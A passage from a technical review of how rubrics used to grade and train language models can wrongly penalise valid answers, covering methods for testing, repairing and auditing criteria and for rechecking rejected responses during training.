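The score on hard prompts fell to 69.7 without the filter and to 71.1 when a model wrote the criteria from the strong response alone, without comparing it with the policy's responses. On three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, the average rose from 56.4 to 62.7, compared with 58.1 for training on the original questions, though each of these figures comes from a single run. The full method lowered the score on a test of strict format instructions from 84.0 to 82.3.

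Narrowing the question makes very specific criteria safer to use. Zhang and colleagues prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them, such as "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding." A criterion like "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to supply that knowledge. Judges agreed more on the specific criteria, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.72 against 0.61, although the sample included only 59 of the general ones. On an open question, such specific criteria could easily exclude valid answers, so the method depends on the narrowed question really having one core answer.

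A model decides whether it does, and the experiments do not measure how often valid answers still fail. Step 4 can turn an optional detail from the strong response into a criterion. The filter in step 5 does not distinguish questions the policy often fails because they are hard from those it often fails because their rubrics are rigid. Narrowing also helps only with training prompts that a developer can change. When a user asks an open question, the model still has to answer it, and someone may have to grade the answer. The gain on creative writing suggests that practice on narrow questions did not damage performance on open ones, but a preference score does not measure whether the model's answers became less varied.

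### Testing whether a criterion is necessary

If the question has to stay open, a developer can test each criterion before adding it to the rubric. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) start with an empty rubric and consider proposed criteria one at a time, keeping each only if satisfying it makes answers better.

One example asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric already requires the response to select 29, and a model proposes adding a criterion that the response check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. The system then produces four answers.

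| Answer | How a model produces it | What it contains | Two steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | writes it to satisfy the new criterion | factorises 21, 27 and 33, then shows that 29 is prime | yes |
| Stripped | edits the full answer to violate the criterion | only the letter of the right option | no |
| Alternative | writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion | 29 is the only option not divisible by 3 | no |
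| Expanded | edits the alternative answer to satisfy the criterion | the same reason, split into two steps | yes |

Another model compares the answers in pairs. It rates the full answer above the stripped one because the edit removed all the reasoning. It rates the alternative and expanded answers equally good, which shows that a good answer can have reasoning without having two steps. The system keeps a criterion only if the answer that satisfies it wins in both pairs, so it rejects this one.

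Asking a model to pick the better of two rubrics just by reading them works poorly. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the better HealthBench rubric 40 per cent of the time from the text alone, and 91 per cent of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so 15 and 76 per cent of the time. The poor results from text alone are consistent with Dixit and Hosseini's finding that models rarely agree on whether a criterion is defective.

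The paper also gives a theoretical reason for comparing answers. Consider all the answers that satisfy the current rubric. Let p be the share of them that also satisfy the new criterion, and let Δ be the average quality of those that satisfy it minus the average quality of those that do not. If training produces a policy that always satisfies its rubric and otherwise changes as little as possible, adding the criterion changes the policy's average quality by

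(1 − p)Δ

The policy from the previous section uses Heron's formula in 80 per cent of its correct answers to triangle problems, so p is 0.8 if the rubric so far requires only the right area. Both methods are equally good, so Δ is zero and adding a criterion that requires the formula would not raise average quality. If the Heron solutions were slightly clearer and scored 0.1 higher on average, the criterion would raise average quality by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and might pass the test, even though solutions using the height would still be valid. The test can therefore reject criteria that do not improve answers, but it may keep some that the task does not require.

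Across nine sets of responses with known preferences, grading with rubrics built this way identified the better response 79.2 per cent of the time, against 71.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Without the alternative and expanded answers, the figure was 76.1 per cent. The method's advantage was smaller in training, where three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than with the next-best rubrics on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style.

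The test depends on whether a model can think of a good alternative. If it can't, the alternative answer will be weak, the edit will improve it, and a rigid criterion will pass. The alternative must also satisfy every criterion already in the rubric, so a rigid criterion added early can exclude other approaches from later tests. If the triangle rubric already required Heron's formula, no later alternative could use the height. Yang and colleagues add that the comparing model may misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code.

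### Adding and pruning

*Rubricon* starts from a full draft instead. A model writes five draft rubrics for a task, using sample responses from a strong model. The system then tests each criterion on five responses from the strong model and three from a weaker one. The criterion's *strong–weak edge* is the strong model's pass rate minus the weaker model's, and the system keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

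The system then adds criteria in four steps. It takes useful ones from the rejected drafts, covers any explicit request in the prompt that the rubric missed, looks for faults in deliberately bad responses, and looks for omissions in a response written to satisfy the whole rubric. It then removes any criterion whose edge is below −0.10 or that a model flags as one an evasive or weak response could satisfy. The system can repeat the adding and pruning.

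The edge is only a partial defence against rigid criteria, because the system uses it to remove them only if the strong model departs from them more often than the weak one. Suppose a criterion requires Heron's formula, and four of the five strong responses and one of the three weak ones use it. The edge is 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the system keeps the criterion. If only one strong response and two weak ones use the formula, the edge is 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.47, and the system removes the criterion.

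*Rubricon* describes another step that was tried and abandoned. A model compared a response with a human expert's correct answer, listed the response's apparent flaws and turned them into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which risked penalising valid alternatives. The paper gives no figures for the abandoned step. In the steps that were kept, the model that looks for faults sees only the task and the response, so it has no expert answer to copy.

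They also found that the human-written responses in HealthBench did not score highly under HealthBench's own expert rubrics, so they treated these responses as examples rather than ideal answers. The responses may have been mediocre, or the rubrics may have missed some of their merits.

The developers evaluated the rubrics by how closely their rankings of responses from eight models matched those of expert rubrics. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.408 after one round of adding and pruning and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. A model trained on the finished rubrics scored 0.739 on held-out HealthBench prompts, compared with 0.708 for one trained on the competing method's rubrics. But all these tests use expert rubrics as the standard. If an expert rubric penalises a valid alternative, a generated rubric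 that also penalises it will match the expert rubric more closely.

### Learning from varied strong answers

A rubric writer who has seen several good answers is less likely to mistake one of them for the only good answer. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses many strong answers to refine a rubric, though mainly so that the rubric can distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

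They support this aim with a formula. Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rubric assigns rewards over the same range but perhaps in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true quality of answers that receive reward u, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. After training, the average true quality is

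∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to answers with rewards near the top. If β is 0.1, an answer with reward 1 gets about 148 times the weight of one with reward 0.5. By this formula, a rubric that gives an excellent but unexpected answer a middling reward can do a lot of damage, because a worse answer then gets the most weight.

In their method, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt. The system scores a pool of answers with it and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric to reflect the differences between them, and the process repeats. The most varied pool had 16 answers per prompt from a range of strong models. The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of a stronger version of the same model. The table gives the results for medical prompts.

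| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Variety added 3 points to the medical win rate, but only 0.7 points for finance and 0.4 to 1.0 points for general prompts. The researchers had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the wins, to remove differences in preference between the two roles. The HealthBench scores are therefore more independent evidence than the win rates.

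Using varied answers does not guarantee a more permissive rubric. When Zhang and colleagues had a model classify the changes to the medical rubrics, only 5.6 per cent broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, while 16.7 per cent required the response to state or justify something explicitly. Comparing two strong answers naturally produces a criterion that one of them fails. In the published example, the two answers tied until the system added a criterion that urgent imaging is necessary to confirm the diagnosis. That criterion may be medically sound, but the same procedure could turn a harmless difference in method into a requirement.

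The instructions for the first rubric suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, which encourages writers to make them demanding. But they also recommend the wording "names any of the following" when several answers are right, such as the three winners of the 2023 physics Nobel Prize. That wording is safe when the writer can list every right answer.

A developer who wants to protect valid alternatives could test the rubric on varied answers that qualified reviewers accept as equally good. Any criterion that some of these answers fail is a candidate for broadening or removal. The developer could also run this test on the policy's own attempts.

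### Listing errors instead of answers

Some questions have too many good answers to list, but their serious errors can be listed. The rubric for the earlier question about three ways to keep a house warmer without turning up the heating gave no credit for secondary glazing. A more open version could give one point for each of three distinct measures that would reduce heat loss. It could deduct points for repeating a measure in different words and for advising someone to use more heating or block a vent that a gas appliance needs. A response with three unusual but sound ideas would get full marks.

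Chen and colleagues call criteria that come from past failures *error-inductive*. Drawing on past failures matters because, as Gunjal and colleagues suggested, it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make. *Rubricon* has a model write bad responses that the current rubric might overlook, rather than relying on such predictions. Another model lists the concrete defects in those responses, and a further call turns any defects the rubric missed into criteria. This step raised the average rank correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round.

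A rubric that lists only errors to avoid would reward a blank response. *Rubricon* describes a version of this problem in a question about a friend who had eaten peanuts and was struggling to breathe. The system removed criteria such as not reassuring the user that the situation is manageable at home, because an evasive response could satisfy them without giving any help. A rubric therefore has to award points for useful content and should deduct them for errors. The size of the deduction also matters, because a wrongly listed error, like the pitfall about estimating values from a chart, can take away all of a good answer's points.

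A weighted sum can also deduct too few points for a serious error. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written court judgments using an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. *SoK* recommends defining such errors in advance, although the Polish study did not test whether this would have corrected the model's scores.

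### The triangle rubric, rewritten

The triangle rubric gives 3 of its 10 points for using Heron's formula. Editing the height solution to use Heron's formula makes it different but no better, so the comparison between the two versions is a tie and the criterion should be removed. The semi-perimeter criterion should be removed for the same reason.

Deleting both lines would leave no way to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless answer. The version below keeps some partial credit without naming a method. It also keeps the 10-point total for every response, so a correct answer does not lose points on lines that do not apply to it.

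| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 84 as its only final answer, in any equivalent form (10 points) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| If not, uses a method that would give this triangle's area without the slip (2) | n/a | n/a | 2 | 0 |
| If the method is sound, later steps are right for the figures it reached (2) | n/a | n/a | 2 | n/a |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Answers A and B now score the same. C gets credit for setting up Heron's formula and for correctly taking the square root of its wrong product, because the multiplication error should count only once. The third line applies only to sound methods. Otherwise D, which wrongly assumes a right angle but then calculates correctly, would also earn 2 points. The group-relative advantages are +0.94 for A and B, −0.47 for C and −1.41 for D, so the update no longer favours C over B. If a group contained only answers like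 C and D, the update would still favour C.

A response that says only "84" also gets full marks, because the prompt asks for nothing else. If the prompt asked the model to show its work, the rubric would need a line for a clear justification, again without naming a method.

The new rubric is harder to apply because the judge has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is sound. In the triangle problem, that decision affects only wrong answers and is worth at most 0.4, so a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one, even if the judge misjudges its method. Medical questions often have no final answer to limit the effect of such mistakes. For example, the criterion about sodium bicarbonate could require a safe dose and a recognised way of estimating it instead of one particular formula, but the judge would then need to know which methods doctors recognise.

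### Tasks that may not suit a rubric

Better wording may not be enough for some tasks. *SoK* acknowledges that qualities such as judgment and persuasiveness may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance. The strongest evidence comes from JudgmentBench, in which practising lawyers assessed model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted for three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with that order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored them against rubrics. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' own orderings better when it compared answers in pairs (a correlation of 0.38) than when it used the rubrics (0.20).

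Pairwise comparison is also attractive for unanticipated answers because the grader can prefer a good idea that nobody listed. On this view, the mistake is trying to write down everything that makes an answer good, and more careful criteria will reduce the problem but not solve it.

*SoK* argues that the test may have unusually favoured pairwise comparison. The prompts that set the quality levels changed every aspect of an answer together, so one answer was better than the other in every respect. Two real answers may each cover points that the other misses, and rubrics are good at recording such differences. Also, no one had validated the rubrics in JudgmentBench against graded answers. Cope and colleagues studied 205 student scripts from four US law-school exams and found that comparing answers in pairs using the professor's rubric did no better than scoring them with it. Model judges that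 compare answers also tend to favour longer ones, and the order in which the answers appear can affect their judgments.

Pairwise comparison also gives no reasons that a candidate could contest, and each candidate's grade depends on the other candidates. These are serious objections for an exam, but they matter less for GRPO, which uses only the differences between rollouts for the same prompt. The number of judge calls need not rule it out either, since comparing every pair among 16 rollouts takes 120 calls, about as many as scoring each rollout separately on seven or eight criteria.

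Without stated reasons, though, a developer would find it harder to notice that the judge is systematically biased against a valid method. With a rubric, the developer can find the line about Heron's formula and delete it. For tasks that mix firm requirements with matters of taste, *SoK* suggests adding either a pairwise comparison or a small overall score to the rubric, and says these combinations still need testing.

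## How can wrongly penalised answers be found?

*RubricCraft*, by Hasanbeig and colleagues, starts from the observation that reading a criterion cannot show whether it is fair, because its fairness depends on the answers competent solvers produce. For example, a criterion that requires Heron's formula looks reasonable, but it wrongly penalises a solver who uses the triangle's height instead.

Finding wrongly penalised answers has been compared to differential testing in software. Engineers give the same input to several programs written to one specification, and a difference in the results suggests that a program or the specification is wrong. In rubric-based grading, attempts at the task correspond to the programs, and the list of criteria corresponds to the specification.

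### Criteria change as people grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people cannot fully settle their own criteria in advance either. In the study, nine software practitioners used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The user then marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those grades. The outputs in the study came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

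Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

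That change may have corrected a criterion that was too strict. But the prompt asked for entities that appear in a knowledge base like Wikipedia, so the change may instead have lowered a sensible standard to suit a weak model. One of the two participants also said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A reviewer who does this will keep rejecting valid answers even after noticing the problem.

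Participants also read the same instruction differently. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags. One participant took this to mean that "#Nike" in a tweet should not be listed at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades.

The participants were all experienced developers and had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The study did not test this.

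A separate experiment in the paper shows that a list of criteria can look sensible and still fail many good answers. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions written by a model and found 51 good. They then chose four criteria: no negative reviews, no links, correct formatting and a limited word count. EvalGen turned these into checks using 16 of the grades. The checks caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, but they also failed 39 per cent of the good ones, or about 20.

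### A grid of criteria and attempts

*RubricCraft* replaces the person's grading with a comparison of many attempts. It has four steps.

1. Several models attempt the task. The developer varies the model family, the amount of reasoning and the software around the model, to get different approaches and not only the best ones.
2. A judge marks every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence for each verdict.
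3. Another model, the analyser, looks for faults in the resulting grid and estimates how much each one affects the scores.
4. A fourth model edits the faulty criteria, and the judge grades the attempts again.

The table of triangle answers at the start is a small grid of this kind. Each row gives the score of one answer. The column for Heron's formula has a "no" for B, a correct answer, and a "yes" for C, a wrong one, so the criterion needs a closer look. Hasanbeig and colleagues define four faults by the pattern each produces in the grid.

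| Fault | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Unfair | attempts that do what the task asks still fail the criterion |
| Incomplete | attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers |
| Non-discriminative | every attempt gets the same verdict |
| Non-checkable | the verdict changes when the judge repeats it or sees the criterion reworded |

These patterns are only warnings. A criterion that most attempts fail may be unfair or just hard, so the judge has to cite evidence. The analyser re-examines the evidence for each failing verdict and considers whether the attempt or the criterion is at fault. B fails the semi-perimeter criterion because it never mentions 21, but the prompt did not require the semi-perimeter, so the criterion is at fault. C fails the final-answer criterion because it reports 86, which is C's own error. Similarly, a criterion that every attempt meets may be a safety requirement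 worth keeping.

The method depends on the attempts being different. If all of them use Heron's formula, the grid contains no evidence against the criterion that requires it. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their test by asking a model for an alternative.

### What RubricCraft found in spreadsheets

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their method on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks such as repairing a financial model. The median task has 142 cells to get right and 6,374 others to leave unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each submitted one workbook for each of 259 tasks, 777 in total.

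A GPT-5.6 Sol judge graded each workbook from 0 to 4 with two rubrics. One came from *RubricCraft*, and the same model wrote the other from the task and the original workbook, with no advice on rubric writing. A grade below 3 counts as a fail, and a grade of at least 3.5 as a pass. The benchmark also has an exact checker, which accepts a workbook only if every target cell matches a reference workbook and at least 99.8 per cent of the other cells are unchanged.

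| Error | Workbooks | *RubricCraft* | Plain rubric | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a workbook that the exact checker accepts | 190 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% by definition |
| Fails a near-complete workbook (at least 95% of target cells match) | 331 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 42.6% |
| Fails a workbook that differs only in cells the task did not ask to change | 37 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Passes a wrong workbook (under 80% of target cells match) | 312 | 29.5% | 42.6% | 0% by definition |

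The zero in the first row is little evidence of how the rubrics treat unanticipated answers, because the 190 workbooks match the reference in every target cell. Removing them from the 331 near-complete workbooks leaves 141, all of which the exact checker rejected. The percentages imply that the *RubricCraft* rubrics failed about 8 of these and the plain rubrics about 17. These 141 workbooks are a better test of how each rubric treats unexpected answers, although some contain real mistakes.

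One task asked the model to audit a workbook for a company buyout and fix errors, including typed-in values that should be formulas. One model replaced the typed value 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculates the same figure as 0.018 + 0.035. All 21 target cells were correct, but the exact checker rejected the workbook because 46 of 4,436 other cells did not match the reference. The first mismatch it reported was the new link. The judge gave the workbook full marks with the *RubricCraft* rubric, which explicitly accepted equivalent links. With the plain rubric, the judge gave it 2.3 out of 4, citing other omissions that the researchers did not verify.

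*RubricCraft* had an advantage in the comparison because its rubric writer saw how the reference workbook differed from the original, while the writer of the plain rubric did not. This information and the more detailed writing instructions seem to explain the improvement, because repairing the rubrics on a single attempt brought no measurable gain. When the judge graded Astra's workbooks three times, it passed 32.7 per cent of the wrong ones with the unrepaired rubrics and 32.1 per cent with the repaired ones. It did not fail any of the 61 workbooks that the exact checker accepted, even with the plain rubrics.

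Attempts from three model families exposed different faults. They led to changes in 29 rubrics, including 20 in which a single attempt had revealed no fault. On 27 tasks where the varied attempts prompted a repair, the repaired rubrics fully covered 48.6 per cent of the benchmark's required fixes, up from 38.5 per cent before. Repairs based on a single attempt showed no such rise.

Reviewer agents then audited 19 of the 20 repairs that only the varied attempts had prompted. They compared each repair with the cells where the models' workbooks and the reference disagreed, and judged that 11 repairs improved the rubric, 4 made it worse and 4 were neutral. They also judged the reference wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so someone who checked those rubrics against the reference could have missed the fault.

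These results show that varied attempts can locate faults, but they are weak evidence that automatic repair makes grading more accurate. Language models did the audit, and the researchers tested the repairs on the same workbooks that prompted them. On the audited tasks, the repairs also raised the share of Astra's "wrong" workbooks that passed from 11 to 61 per cent. Some of that increase comes from correcting a bad reference, and some from accepting mistakes that several models share. A developer would need an expert to tell the two apart.

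Other wrong penalties in the experiments arose because the submitted workbooks contained formulas but no stored results, not because of the criteria. In one task, the judge read an old gross profit figure from the original file, took it for the model's answer and gave the corrected workbook 1.6 out of 4. In two other runs, the judge worked out the formulas and gave the same workbook 4. When the workbooks were recalculated before grading, the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that changed between runs fell from 16.5 to 9.1 per cent. A developer should therefore check what the judge saw before rewriting a criterion.

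### Clues in the text of a rubric

*RubricCraft* needed an average of about 14 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task. Signals computed from the rubric and the prompt alone would remove the need to collect attempts. The most detailed work on such signals builds on the taxonomy in *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the earlier figures on rigid rubrics. To develop the taxonomy, three experts annotated 85 rubrics in four rounds and revised the categories after each round. The later edition, by Aich, Qi and colleagues, lists nine failure modes.

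| Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | terms such as "clear" or "professional" with no objective anchor |
| Ungrounded verification | a factual check with no reference, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic | several requirements in one criterion, with no consistent partial credit |
| Missing criteria | a requirement of the prompt that no criterion covers |
| Rigid | a stricter or narrower requirement than the prompt asks for, such as a particular tool or degree of precision |
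| Redundant criteria | two or more criteria that score the same behaviour |
| Hackability | a top score is available for superficial features such as length or keywords |
| Misaligned | the wrong objective, or a false assumption about the task |
| Miscalibrated weighting | minor points can outweigh failure on the main requirement |

The first edition put rigid and misaligned criteria in one category. Separating them helps because they need different repairs. For example, the requirement to use Heron's formula is rigid and needs to be broadened or removed, while the requirement to give Japanese users a Brazilian emergency number is misaligned and needs a different number.

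One signal for both faults is the *content validity ratio*, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for choosing test questions. A panel decides whether each item is essential. If n of the N panel members say that it is, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose a panel of five assesses the triangle rubric.

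| Criterion | Members who call it essential | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 84 as the answer | 5 | 1.0 |
| States the semi-perimeter | 1 | −0.6 |
| Applies Heron's formula | 2 | −0.2 |

The average is about 0.07. If a single criterion asking for a sound method replaced the two method criteria, and four members called it essential, it would score 0.6 and the average would rise to 0.8.

In the later edition, the panel consists of the five GPT-5.5 personas mentioned earlier. A model generates them from the task description without access to the rubric. For a review of how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, they were a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. If GPT-5.5 fails to recognise that a second method is acceptable, all five personas may rate the first method as essential. A harmless criterion that gives a little credit for useful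 extra detail can also have a low ratio.

The researchers also used their deliberately damaged rubrics, made from 60 expert-written ones, to test whether such signals can identify a fault. For the rigid version, a model rewrote half the criteria in each rubric to require one exact wording, format, order or method. Each of the other versions contained one other kind of fault. The researchers computed 17 signals for each rubric, including the average content validity ratio, the relevance of the criteria to the task and the amount of duplication, and trained a simple classifier to identify the fault from them.

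On tasks it had not seen in training, the classifier identified the fault in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.7 per cent for a strong language model asked directly and 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight faults. The comparison with the language model overstates the advantage of the signals, because the classifier received the change in each signal relative to the undamaged original, while the language model received only one version of the rubric. A developer who audits a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with.

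The classifier often confused rigid and misaligned rubrics, since both faults sharply lower the content validity ratio. This confusion matters little for finding wrongly penalised answers, because valid work can lose marks under either fault. The ratio also gives some warning of rigidity when there is no original rubric for comparison. When the researchers compared a random rigid rubric with a random clean one, the rigid rubric had the higher average ratio only 15 per cent of the time.

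But half the criteria in those rubrics were rigid, and the constraints were deliberately arbitrary. In the experiment, the average ratio fell by about 1.35 times the share of criteria that the model had damaged. At that rate, one rigid criterion in ten would lower the average by about 0.14, which normal variation between rubrics could easily hide. The ratios of individual criteria are more useful here, because a developer can start with the criteria that have the lowest ratios and look for good answers that fail them.

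### Choosing responses for expert review

Only qualified reviewers can settle some cases, and they have time to read few responses. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of rejected answers, but random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, reviewers read 200 rejected responses to find 18 valid ones.

A developer could instead ask a second judge to assess each response from the prompt alone, without the rubric, and send experts the responses that this judge rates highly but that score low on the rubric. Answer B is a good candidate because it scores 0.4 on the rubric, while a judge that checks the geometry would find nothing wrong.

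About 180 of the 2,000 rejected answers in the hypothetical audit were valid. Suppose the second judge approves 70 per cent of the valid answers and 10 per cent of the rest.

| Second judge | Valid | Invalid | Total | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 126 | 182 | 308 | 41% |
| Does not approve | 54 | 1,638 | 1,692 | 3% |

Experts who read 200 of the 308 approved responses would find about 82 valid answers instead of 18. They would miss the 54 valid answers in the other group, so they should also read a random sample of it. No published study appears to have tested this way of choosing responses from a rubric grader. The result depends heavily on the second judge. A judge biased towards long, confident answers would fill the experts' list with them, and one that does not recognise an unusual method would leave out the answers that most need review.

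EvalGen uses an early form of the same idea, with a person as the second judge. When the user marks an output as good, the tool treats it as meeting every criterion and lowers its rating of any check that fails the output. It also uses the check results to estimate which ungraded outputs are likely to be poor, which helps it choose what to show the user next. When reviewing the results for all 100 outputs, eight of the nine participants looked for errors in a similar way, going through the checks one by one and looking at the outputs each had failed.

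Disagreement among judges that share a rubric is a weaker signal, since they tend to agree when a criterion is clear, even if it is wrong. Qi and colleagues tested this on 50 rubrics, 18 of which the experts had labelled misaligned or rigid. Low agreement among judges identified those 18 with an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.53 for labelling every rubric misaligned or rigid. GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 when given each rubric and the taxonomy's definitions.

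Judges may also disagree only because one is more lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined 25,600 rollouts from training runs that used two judges, and the system set aside about 6,500 of them because the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of those cases. In one, the rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it well above the other judge's score. The criterion was clear, so an expert looking for ambiguous wording would have found none.

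Resolving disagreements between judges does not necessarily make grades more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and dialogue. A model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human grades. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the researchers' test for an improvement. Disagreement may still help decide what an expert should read, which this experiment did not test, but the expert's judgment has to inform any rewrite of the rubric.

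Unanimous verdicts need review too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five cases in which all five judges gave the top mark for coherence but the human label was one level lower. Those judges were too generous, but a valid answer that every judge wrongly fails would be just as hard to find. The paper recommends analysing unanimous verdicts separately from split ones, which a developer could do by reserving part of the expert sample for responses that every judge rejected.

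Developers can also look for equivalent answers with different scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to change a default file permission, and 12 of the 14 submitted fixes made the same effective change as the reference. Four of those 12 changed nothing else. Three of the four scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24, so the judge must have scored at least one of them wrongly. An engineer can see this without knowing the ideal score. To find rigid criteria, developers can compare correct answers that use different methods. If correct triangle answers get different scores depending on their method, the developer should examine the criteria that separate them.

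Experts reviewing a response need to record more than whether its score is fair. In *APTER* (2026), a training system with rubrics based on expert criteria, experts examine cases where they disagree with the judge and sort them into four groups.

| Finding | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The response really failed | C reports 86 as the triangle's area | keep the penalty |
| The judge was wrong | the judge overlooks a correct instruction because the response paraphrases it | correct the judge |
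| The rubric for this prompt is flawed | the rubric requires Heron's formula | revise the criterion or its weight |
| The general criteria behind the rubric are flawed | every mathematics rubric must require the textbook method | revise the general criteria |

The examples here are illustrative. The last two groups matter most for finding further errors, because one flawed criterion can affect many responses. For example, after an expert accepts a solution that used the triangle's height, the developer can search the records for other rejected answers that lost points on the same criterion. If the fault is in the general criteria, the search should extend to every rubric a model wrote from them.

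Expert comments can also reveal criteria missing from a rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses experts' margin comments on a text to refine a rubric. For reviews of research proposals, the refined rubric gained criteria on organisation, clarity and the use of earlier literature. Such additions can give credit for merits that the first rubric ignored, but they can also turn one expert's preference into a requirement. The revised rubric therefore needs the same test on varied good answers as a new one. In *APTER*, the general criteria stay fixed during each training run, so a fault that experts find in them during a run can't be corrected until the next one.

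## How can rewards be corrected once training has begun?

While a faulty rubric stays in place, the policy keeps learning from the wrong rewards. During training, a developer can recheck rejected responses, adjust the rewards for known error rates, or change the rubric. Most of the evidence on rechecking and adjusting comes from mathematics, where a reference answer usually settles whether a rejection was a mistake.

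### Rechecking what the first grader rejected

An *appeal* sends a response that the first grader rejected to a second, usually slower, grader. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an appeal step for mathematics after measuring how often a common answer matcher, Prime Verifier, rejected correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered more than 250,000 problems four times each. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models compared each rejected answer with the reference answer, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5 per cent) correct. The researchers counted these as false negatives and checked 200 by hand, finding only one that was wrong.

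There were about a million answers to the problems, so if the matcher correctly accepted most of the others, its false-negative rate could have been as low as about 10 per cent. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in one of the two answers, such as "odd" where the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants", followed by differences in formatting and notation.

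The errors were more frequent in training, on 5,000 hard problems, where on average about 20 per cent of rollouts were false negatives. Early on, the matcher marked every rollout wrong for about half of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35 per cent. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15 per cent of the prompts, although it had solved each of them at least once.

Rechecking every rejection with a large model during training takes too much compute, so Xu and colleagues trained a small one. They collected 638,000 examples, some of them real rejections and others correct answers that a larger model had reformatted, rounded or rearranged. After language models had labelled all the examples, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 159,000 of them, half of them correct. The trained model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and returns "True"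 or "False". A version that reasoned before answering worked about as well, but a training run with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

During training, the small model checks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, and those the small model accepts get the full reward. This check added 6 per cent to the training time. The table gives the share of questions that each of two policies answered correctly after training.

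| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, matcher alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with appeals | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

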